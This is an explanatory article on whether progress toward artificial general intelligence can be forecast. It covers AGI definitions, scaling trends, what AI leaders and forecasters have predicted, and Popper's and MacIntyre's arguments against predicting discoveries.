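# Is progress toward artificial general intelligence predictable or open-ended? The disagreement among AI developers, researchers and forecasters

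## What "predictable" and "open-ended" mean in this dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI developers, researchers and forecasters disagree about whether anyone can predict when it will arrive. Some call progress open-ended because they think that AGI depends on discoveries nobody can foresee and that the limits of today's methods will not limit the field. Others call progress predictable and estimate an arrival date by extrapolating from how fast AI has improved. Each word covers more than one claim, so two people can accept the same evidence and still argue because they have different claims in mind.

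### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can do any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, notes that Gubrud was writing about international security. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 as the title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel.

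Later definitions of AGI differ widely in how much ability they require. OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework rates generality and performance separately. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system in this framework performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and scores systems out of 100 with tests adapted from human psychology in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27. GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing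 new long-term memories. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a much higher standard for one of its milestones, which requires AI to beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines.

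By some definitions, AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports wide disagreement among experts too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent machine would learn better from far less text.

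More capable models may not settle what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls the dispute of 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted. Anyone who offers a date for AGI therefore has to say which definition they mean, because otherwise the forecast can turn out right under one definition and wrong under another.

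### How developers build models, and how forecasters extend trends

Today's leading models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Training them takes *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In *pretraining*, the developer has the network predict large amounts of text and other data, piece by piece, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) observes that the training stages after pretraining have recently begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. After training, the parameters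 stay fixed, but a developer can still improve the model's results by using more compute when it runs, for instance by letting it reason at length before it answers. There are therefore at least three ways to turn compute into ability, and a curve fitted when developers relied mainly on pretraining may not describe the other two.

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. The measurements may be of inputs, such as compute, or of results on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Many of these quantities grow exponentially, and a convenient way to describe such growth is by its *doubling time*. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Doubling every six months multiplies compute by 4 in one year,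 16 in two years and 1,024 in five. On an ordinary graph, that curve looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. On a *logarithmic scale*, where equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), it becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

The arithmetic behind the ruler is short:

time to reach a target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present value)

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or five years if each takes six months. If the forecaster has set the target ten times too low, correcting it adds 3.3 doublings, or twenty months. If the doubling time stretches to nine months, the five years become seven and a half. When growth is fast, then, a misplaced target changes the forecast fairly little, provided the exponential trend continues, which the method itself cannot check. Sarma and colleagues credit the method with a reasonable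 record in related fields such as computer chips, but add that it assumes continuity and so cannot anticipate a breakthrough or a plateau.

### Five claims inside "progress is predictable"

The sentence "AI progress is predictable" can mean any of the following, and each can be true or false separately.

1. Forecasters can predict the inputs to AI: chips, money and data.
2. Given the inputs, developers can predict a model's training error.
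3. Scores on a given measure of ability follow a steady trend.
4. That measure tracks general ability.
5. Forecasters can predict the date of AGI.

Long records support claim 1, at least for hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year over six decades, and spending on hardware about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Multiplied together, these rates come close to the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs, which is equivalent to the six-month doubling time. Growth in spending is less certain to continue because it depends on investors, whose decisions depend partly on their own guesses about AGI. Data may also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Whether model-generated data can fully replace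 it is an open question.

Claim 2 rests on *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that link a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. In the usual form, each doubling of an input cuts the error by about the same fraction. But people want useful skill from a model, and that can rise very unevenly while error falls smoothly. Suppose a job has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of such jobs. At 90% it finishes about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. Someone who counted only finished jobs would see the model go from nearly useless to fairly good, though its reliability on each step rose by only 15 points.

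Claim 3 is always about a particular measure, and may hold for some measures but not others. Benchmarks with a maximum score become less useful for testing it as models approach that score. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, the best models rose from roughly 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the level of human experts, which left little room to measure further progress. Forecasters therefore prefer scales with no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, or a single index made from many benchmarks.

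People who accept the first three claims often disagree about claim 4. The case for it is that the same models do competent work in coding, mathematics and medicine, which is hard to explain if they have learned nothing general. The case against it is that the tests are incomplete. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and warn that many good benchmarks are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of researchers, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful a model is in the real world. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI to explore unfamiliar environments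 and work out the goal without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect result would not prove AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) adds that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without drawing on the science of human intelligence testing, which has a working definition of it. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception.

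Claim 5, unlike the other four, requires a threshold score at which a machine counts as AGI. A person could accept claims 1 to 4 and still reject claim 5 because nobody knows what that score is, or because AI might start to speed up AI research and change the trend. Genewein and colleagues note that there is no historical precedent for this process to fit a model to. The reverse position is less common but coherent, since an engineer who knows what a company will train next year might predict the date of AGI fairly well without believing in any long-run trend.

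### Two meanings of "open-ended"

"Open-ended" can describe the path of progress, meaning that nobody can foresee the discoveries it will depend on. It can also describe the ceiling, meaning that current methods set no limit on how far AI will go. (Computer scientists have a formal definition as well, built on what an observer is able to predict.)

Someone can believe that the path of AI progress is unforeseeable and still expect a ceiling. A researcher with this view would expect surprises until today's methods are exhausted, and then a stall. Others expect few surprises and no ceiling. In the position that Sarma and colleagues call "continuation and sufficiency", there is no principled reason for scaling laws to fail at any particular size, and reaching AGI mostly requires scaling up the present approach.

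"No ceiling" can mean either that today's methods will be enough on their own or that they will stop producing progress and new ones will replace them. Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that the current recipe will not reach human-level AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They expect more radical changes, such as new architectures, when the current approach hits its limit, and call it "near impossible" to predict those changes and their effects. If scaling stalls, people who expected today's methods to be enough should change their minds, but those who expected new methods to replace them have no reason to.

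Claim 3 can also be true even if no one can foresee the path. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn this year but can predict roughly how many. Something similar seems to have happened with algorithms. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, largely through many small improvements. Probably no one could have listed those improvements in advance. Surprises average out when they are small and numerous. If AGI depends on two or three big ideas, the surprises would not average out, and the trend could break at any of them. Much of the dispute is about which of these situations AI is in.

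Whether progress is predictable is also a separate question from whether it is fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a plateau near current abilities and a dramatic acceleration as equally plausible by 2030, and anyone who thinks the date of AGI is unknowable has to allow that it could come next year or next century. A predictable event can be distant, as with eclipses that astronomers date hundreds of years ahead. With ten doublings to go, progress that follows a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic scale reaches the target in five years if the doubling time is six months, and in a century if it is ten years.

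### Why expected dates matter

Some commitments already depend on a forecast. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and gives as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If claim 5 is false, nobody can tell when that condition holds. Companies face the same problem when they divide chips among safety research, serving customers and training stronger models, because a company that expects AGI in two years has reason to divide them differently from one that expects it in twenty. For governments, Sarma and colleagues point to planning exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

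Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues read this as an implicit forecast of when AGI will arrive, though companies may also spend because they fear falling behind. For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also depended on how AGI was defined, because Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to specify when that would be. One reported version defined AGI by the capacity to earn about $100 billion in profit. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any announcement. In April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with fixed dates, so the licence now runs through 2032 and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030,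 regardless of technical progress.

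## What company leaders, researchers and forecasters have said

Few people in this dispute accept or reject all five claims. Most expect compute to keep growing for some years, and models' prediction error to fall as compute grows. They disagree about whether scores on today's tests track general ability and whether anyone can predict when AGI will arrive. Several have changed their minds since 2023.

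### Sutskever, LeCun and Hassabis on what is missing

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that researchers tried out ideas from 2012 to 2020, then scaled up one recipe, pretraining, until about 2025. Companies loved scaling because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". But the supply of data is finite and the computers are already enormous, so Sutskever expects the field to go back to trying ideas. He does not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will reach that scale in a little over three years, so his prediction could be tested around the start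 of 2029.

Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise far worse than people do. The models of late 2025 scored very well on hard tests, yet one might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that companies make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

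Ilya Sutskever suggests that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move from so little data. Our ancestors needed these skills for hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps we are born with most of what they require. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which our ancestors did not need. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than current AI systems, and that machines could have one too, since people show that it is possible. He allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

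Mathematical results from 2026 are some evidence against Sutskever's comparison of AI models to an over-practised student. AI agents have since found a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and memorised techniques would not have given them that proof ready-made. But software can check proofs, which makes mathematics one of the easiest subjects for a model to practise extensively. Sutskever's more basic objection is about how much practice models need, and a finished proof does not show how much it took.

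Three days after the interview, Sutskever posted a clarification. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. This conflicts slightly with his remark to Patel that current work would "go some distance and then peter out", though he had also said in the interview that it would go on improving. His statements are mostly compatible with the first three claims, but he rejects the fourth, that rising scores mean rising general ability.

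He gave Patel a range of 5 to 20 years, which from late 2025 means 2030 to 2045, for a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result. He pictures it as a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little at first but could learn any job. He points out that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense of the term, because each of us lacks most of the knowledge that the definition requires. His range therefore can't be compared directly with forecasts of a machine that can do every job from the start.

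Sutskever also argues that breakthroughs are hard to see coming. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, used two graphics chips. No single experiment in developing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. If a decisive idea needs so little hardware, forecasters can't predict it from trends in compute spending. Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that researchers adopted it as it proved itself at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed. So even when nobody can foresee an idea, there may be a year or two between its invention and its full effect, when an attentive forecaster could notice it.

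His emphasis has changed since he was at OpenAI. When Patel interviewed him there in 2023, one chapter of the conversation was titled "New ideas are overrated".

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years before leaving to found his own company, thinks language models are the wrong route. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns how the world works largely from video and other sensory data, predicts the results of its actions, and plans accordingly. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in hours. Sutskever agrees but attributes this partly to evolution, since a child's vision is good enough for driving by about the age of five.

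LeCun has also argued from arithmetic. A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that a model never goes back to correct a mistake. Models that reason at length do, and the long proofs of 2026 would have been practically impossible if the formula applied to them with an *e* near 1%. Later evidence has therefore weakened this argument, but the one about learning from sensory data has not yet been tested in a comparable way.

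LeCun only partly agrees with those who think that progress depends on unforeseeable discovery, though people often count him among them. He rejects the claim that language models' test scores track general ability. But he has published a design for what should replace those models, so he thinks he can foresee the next discovery fairly well.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, holds a view closer to the middle. He expects AGI to need scale and perhaps one or two further breakthroughs, and has named memory, long-term planning and learning after training among the gaps. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a collection of leading researchers' remarks on whether AGI needs better algorithms, reports that he puts half of DeepMind's effort into scaling and half into new ideas. He also sets a high standard for AGI, including a test based on Einstein's discovery of general relativity.

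In 2025 Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years, or roughly 2030 to 2035. By October 2026 he was predicting it in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. The near end of his range had moved earlier by more than a year and the far end by about six. He still thinks something is missing, yet he dates its arrival to within a year. Someone who thought AGI needed an idea as rare as relativity could not give a window that narrow, so he may believe that the missing pieces are already taking shape in laboratories, or that with enough researchers at work some adequate idea will turn up on time, even if nobody can say which.

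### Altman on a certain trend in an uncertain order

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the coming generation of models to invent things that were impossible to invent before, given enough compute and some source of feedback. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, released on 6 December 2026, he said these might be video games, chips or possibly space elevators. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him on the order in which such inventions will come: "the order will probably be very unpredictable, but the trend seems certain".

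Forecasters and many of their critics could accept that sentence, since individual surprises can still add up to a steady trend. But Altman went further in doubting his own foresight. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that he found it "hard to have a strong intuition" about models much smarter than people and would not make a confident prediction even about 2029. In an edited Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), Altman admits that OpenAI's intuitions about what its newest internal models can and can't do are often wrong. He adds that at the start of 2026, hardly any expert in AI or mathematics expected what models would be doing in mathematics by the end of the year. He expects big progress in biology and medicine but has no strong view of how much the need for physical experiments will slow it down, and he has heard specialists give very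 different answers.

Altman is sure of the direction of progress, much less sure of its speed, and unsure what a given model will be able to do. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' *perplexity* to help outsiders judge the pace. Perplexity expresses prediction error as a number of options. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is useful, and probably the most predictable number the company has, but it measures prediction error, and Altman says the surprises of 2026 were in the models' skills.

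He also concludes that there should be a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future", and shared limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He and Greg Brockman had proposed the first kind of limit a week earlier. If governments and companies adopted these limits, they would be choosing to make the course of AI more predictable. Forecasters could not have foreseen that choice by extrapolating from past trends.

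Altman's confidence in the trend has grown with experience. He told a16z in October 2025 that when OpenAI found that scaling laws held for language models, he took them for "one giant secret" and thought "we're probably never going to get that lucky again", according to a StationLM transcript, but reasoning models followed. *AGI, ASI, A*I* draws a related lesson from the same years. When GPT-4 appeared, some researchers felt that something more was needed, and the field has since gained reasoning and tool use, which anyone who declared the recipe complete in 2023 would have missed. The collection also quotes John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, as saying "it's hard to know what we need".

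### Google DeepMind's four routes

The longest statement from inside a leading company is *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Its subject is what comes after human-level AI. By artificial superintelligence (ASI), Genewein and colleagues mean a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything. They describe four routes to it, any of which could run alongside the others:

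- more compute, larger models and more data
- changes of method, such as new architectures or ways of training
- large numbers of AGI systems working together, as people do in a company
- AI that improves AI, which then improves it further

Only the first route has a past record to which forecasters can fit a model. New methods are hard to foresee, self-improving AI has no precedent, and researchers poorly understand group behaviour in complex systems. Some researchers at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo and has trained some of the world's largest models, therefore think that extrapolating trends can't forecast three of the four routes.

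Genewein and colleagues multiply growth rates for hardware, spending and algorithms to estimate that *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They are also fairly confident that the cost of what AI can already do will fall. Even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost no more than about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten. But they can't say whether tenfold growth in effective compute will make AI's abilities grow exponentially, linearly or at some rate in between.

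Much depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. As an illustration, if AI made research 40% more productive each year and new results became 35% harder to find, progress would accelerate by about 4% a year. If results became 45% harder instead, it would slow by about 3% a year. Early on, nobody can measure either rate to within ten percentage points, so the same data fit both a take-off and a plateau. Genewein and colleagues therefore rule out neither, saying that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, or might equally run into the natural limits of current methods by then.

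One of the possible obstacles they list, the "abstraction barrier", is close to LeCun's and Sutskever's concerns. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Sutskever sees this missing ability as the whole problem, but they think that even without it, many fast copies of a human-level system could together go well beyond any person.

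They advise maintaining several competing models of progress, tracking the underlying quantities and revising often. Of the five claims, they accept the first, accept the second and third over a limited range, and leave the last open.

### Those who extend the trend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his forecast on a simple extrapolation of AI capabilities. In a 2024 remark quoted in *AGI, ASI, A*I*, he suggested that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you would think "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". By "there" he means what he calls powerful AI, roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that public opinion had swung between excitement and disappointment while the models' abilities grew smoothly.

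Amodei accepts that benchmark scores follow a steady trend and that they track something general. He also gives a hedged date. But no benchmark includes a threshold for "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", so a reader who agrees with him about the rate of progress could choose a different target score and get a different year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, uses a rule of thumb that a trend can be extended about as far into the future as it reaches into the past. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown steadily for over a decade, so the rule allows extending that trend into the late 2030s. But large-scale training of models to reason began around 2024, so a trend based only on those models can be extended no further than about 2029. The rule doesn't determine which limit applies, because that depends on whether reasoning models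 continued the older trend or started a new one.

People who trust trends still disagree about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher who co-founded a company that makes training environments for AI. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% that AI will speed up its own development so much that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. These are different targets, so the thirteen-year gap somewhat overstates their disagreement. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that either probability is high enough that a serious plan is needed.

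They disagree mainly about whether progress will accelerate. Kokotajlo's early date for superintelligence depends on a feedback loop that would make progress faster than its past trend. Extending that trend at a constant rate would give a later date.

### Fast progress, ordinary consequences

Nathan Lambert, who trains openly published models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks many of his colleagues have mistaken rapid progress in engineering for progress towards general superintelligence. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, October 2026) describes his meetings with top researchers who expect AI to be better than them at their own jobs within a few years. He thinks they expect this because they see how quickly models are improving at engineering. He agrees that this improvement is rapid, and expects models to be superhuman at running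 software across thousands of chips within a few years. He also finds it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, or at least the choice of architecture and data for models of the current class.

The results of this kind of work are easy to measure. A program can count how many tokens a chip processes per second, or what an answer costs, and an AI agent can keep trying changes until the number improves. Lambert therefore expects the cost of a given level of ability to fall near-exponentially, perhaps faster than before. He doesn't expect the models to become "dramatically different in nature", and he leaves open whether they will ever have economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

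Lambert therefore accepts the trends but denies that they lead to general superintelligence. He also thinks Sutskever was right about a new age of research, but early, because coding agents now make it easy to try an idea. This could count against his own conclusion. If the field lacks ideas, and each takes a tenth of the labour to test, researchers should find good ones sooner, provided that testing ideas was the slow part rather than thinking of them.

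In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that methods may improve very fast, but adoption depends on how quickly firms retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators. They therefore expect large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. Genewein and colleagues, who consider this "normal" outcome possible, describe it as an effect on the scale of the internet or smartphones, slow enough for societies to adapt.

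Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard AGI as a meaningful milestone, because they think its invention would not by itself change the economy. They could accept that benchmark scores will follow a straight line for years and still deny that this trend predicts when anything important will happen. Their forecast of the overall pace of change is arguably the most confident of all, since they base it on institutions, which have a longer record than AI models.

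Altman has conceded part of their case. In August 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected a quick upheaval in the software industry, and had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He himself still copies and pastes text to handle email and keeps a to-do list by hand, although his company's coding agent, Codex, could do both. A month earlier, he had described an error in the other direction. According to 龙's account of that interview, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, OpenAI feared in early 2025 that its revenue would not keep pace with the computing power it was buying, so it started several side businesses that could use the chips if sales fell short. Industry revenue then grew more steeply than anyone had expected. Spending on AI can evidently grow very fast even while people keep their old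 habits.

### How much the testimony is worth

Company leaders see models months before release and know what they will train next, so they are worth hearing on what AI will do in the coming year. This knowledge helps less with predicting AGI, because seeing an unreleased model solve harder problems than the last one doesn't show them how far away AGI is. Their advantage is limited even in the short term, since Altman has admitted that OpenAI misjudges its own internal models, and the company also made a mistake about revenue. Outsiders have almost nothing to assess when leaders keep their knowledge private. Sutskever, for example, told Patel that he has many opinions on how to make machines learn as people do, but that circumstances prevented him from discussing them.

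Commercial interests can favour either view. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time Sutskever announced the age of research, and $7 billion by August 2026, when it was reportedly close to unveiling a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Its investors need to believe that a new idea can beat a larger data centre. In the interview, Sutskever argued that his rivals spend so much on serving customers that the gap in research computing is smaller than it looks. Patel replied with public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had then raised in total. SSI has since sought more computing power, and in July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported. This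 is consistent with Sutskever's position, since he had always expected research to need "some amount of compute", but it suggests that the amount is considerable.

OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for data centres now on the strength of what models will do later, and a dependable trend is their best argument. LeCun's company, like SSI, depends instead on the trend running out or leading to the wrong place. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* describes these leaders' views as "shaped by the positions they occupy". But people's views can also determine which positions they take. People who believe in scaling join companies with the resources for it, and people who stop believing in it leave to start something else. A match between someone's opinion and their shares is therefore weak evidence that the shares produced the opinion.

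Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Sutskever had no commercial reason to clarify that his competitors' method would continue to work. Hassabis can afford as much scale as almost anyone, but has repeatedly said that scale may not be enough. Altman's concession about slow adoption is not something a company selling AI to businesses would want to advertise. His call for limits on self-improving AI is harder to interpret, because limits would slow OpenAI down but might also protect its position against newer rivals.

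These views are also less independent than a list of them suggests. Sutskever, Altman, Amodei, Schulman and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI, several of them at the same time, and formed their views on much the same early evidence. Any agreement among them that a trend will continue is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers would be.

Some of these claims are also hard to check because their terms are vague. Altman told a16z that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", but Sanders notes that the term has no agreed threshold or set date. In July 2026 Altman called AGI very near and an OpenAI model close to the threshold, and in September, after the next major release, Brockman spoke as if AGI had been reached. The two statements are consistent, but nobody can check either without a definition. Sutskever's position is also hard to test. When Patel asked what it would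 look like for the current approach to stall, he answered that the companies would all look very similar and might still earn "stupendous" revenue. If scores and revenue can keep rising while "something important" is missing, neither can show that he is wrong. A machine that learns a new trade as quickly as a person does could, if it were built by the methods he thinks insufficient.

Some predictions can be checked. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 is bold enough that people should be able to tell whether it came true. Lambert's forecast for the automation of pretraining research can be checked in 2028 or 2029 if someone first defines how much human involvement it allows. Sutskever's range for a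 human-like learner would be wrong if one appeared before 2030, but nobody could show that the range was too optimistic until the end of 2045.

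## Philosophical arguments about predicting discoveries

Sutskever, LeCun and Hassabis think AGI needs ideas the field has not yet worked out. Philosophers have an older, more general argument that nobody can forecast events that depend on new ideas. The philosopher of science Karl Popper summarised it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that let scholars predict its next stages, as Marx predicted the fall of capitalism. If Popper's argument also applies to AGI, nobody can know when it will arrive, however steady the trends look.

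### Popper's argument

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it fails.

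McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling births. He was right that population was growing, but new knowledge changed how many people the land could feed.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found this step convincing on its own, because we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that if someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He published a separate proof in 1982 that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future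 results. Roughly, a machine that worked out today what it would find tomorrow would already have found it.

He also said that the argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge will influence it, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. This limit does little to protect AGI forecasts from the argument, since AGI would itself be a product of research.

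Popper's distinction between laws and trends applies directly to forecasts that extrapolate AI trends. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend describes one stretch of history and may end when the conditions behind it change. The growth of training compute, for example, depends partly on companies' willingness to keep paying for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that science mostly makes conditional predictions, which state that if one thing happens, another will follow. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper could accept the prediction that the largest training runs will be four times bigger next year if spending keeps growing at its present rate, but he would call it a prophecy if it left out the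 condition about spending.

A forecast can also change what it describes. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to destroy them and change their practices. Forecasts of AGI may attract investment that brings it closer, or they may persuade governments to slow its development.

### MacIntyre's wheel and Deutsch's prophecies

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story set in the Stone Age. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first person has to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel. Predicting a radically new concept requires already having the concept, so its invention is no longer in the future.

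*After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of the book, also states that being able to explain a discovery afterwards does not mean that anyone could have predicted it. A historian can now give good reasons why the transformer worked, but this doesn't show that a forecaster could have given them in advance. AI companies are exposed to all four sources of unpredictability in the outline: new concepts, people's inability to reliably predict their own future decisions, rivals' imperfect knowledge of one another, and pure chance.

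MacIntyre nevertheless thought that much of social life is predictable, including many statistical regularities. Some of his own evidence favours extrapolating from past trends. To show how badly social scientists predict, he cited a 1975 comparison of economic forecasts for the OECD, a group of richer countries. Sophisticated forecasts did worse than a naive rule that growth will match its average over the past ten years.

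David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, develops Popper's view further. In an interview with Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which does not. A good explanation is hard to alter while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. His example of prophecy is a forecast of energy production made in 1900, which would have left out nuclear power because physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity. Even if told that nuclear power was coming, the forecaster might have concluded that it would replace fossil fuels by mid-century and prevent global warming, because nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would oppose it.

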